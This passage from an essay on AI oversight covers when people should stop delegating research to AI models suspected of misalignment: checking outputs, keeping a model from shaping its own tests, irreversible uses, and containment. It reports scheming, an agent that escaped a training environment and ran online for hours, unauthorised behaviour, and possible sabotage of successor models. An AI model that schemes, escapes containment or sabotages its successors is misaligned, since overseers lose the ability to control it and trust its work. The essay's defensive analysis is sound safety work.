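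The model leaves out most of what makes an agent suspected of misalignment difficult to use. Alice must estimate the probability that Bob will open the sixth box, but if Bob is scheming, his behaviour with the first five may not help her. She never inspects Bob's work before accepting it, so the model does not show how much a good output check would help. It treats both as ideal reasoners and covers single decisions, not long projects in which small choices add up. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn from experience when to delegate, but warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

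### When to stop delegating

When people can't adequately check a model's output, how they can use it depends on how serious the suspected misalignment is. If they suspect only carelessness, they can still use the model's unchecked theoretical work as a source of ideas. If they have evidence of scheming, they should not act on anything from the model that they can't verify independently.

A model should not build its own tests or, more generally, produce the deciding evidence about its own oversight or release, even if nobody has caught it misbehaving. This rule is hard to apply strictly because almost any research on oversight might one day affect the model that did it. A workable limit is that the decision should still stand without any of the model's contributions that people have not verified for themselves.

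Irreversible uses of a suspected model's research call for similar caution. A laboratory can stop using a faulty training method on small models, but it cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. It can sometimes make a use reversible by introducing the method in stages, with time to find problems before each expansion. If it cannot, it should not rely on the research unless it can establish every property on which safety depends.

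If containment is inadequate, tasks should not be delegated, however slight the suspicion of misalignment and even if the outputs can be checked perfectly. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, quoted in Hindustan Times, describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Recent incidents suggest that laboratories sometimes notice problems or react to them too slowly to have reliable control. The breach of Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September another OpenAI agent got online from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. Before delegating, people should ask how much harm an agent could do before they noticed and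 stopped it. Unless the answer is reassuring, they should reduce its access or not run it.

A developer that delays a model's release still has to decide whether staff should use it for research. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back from public release in September because of unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press. But a model used inside a laboratory may have access to code, computing power and training systems that no customer has.

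The same conditions should apply to capabilities research. If a laboratory took a model suspected of misalignment off alignment research but let it keep building more capable systems, the model could still sabotage its successors, and safety researchers would have less help keeping up.
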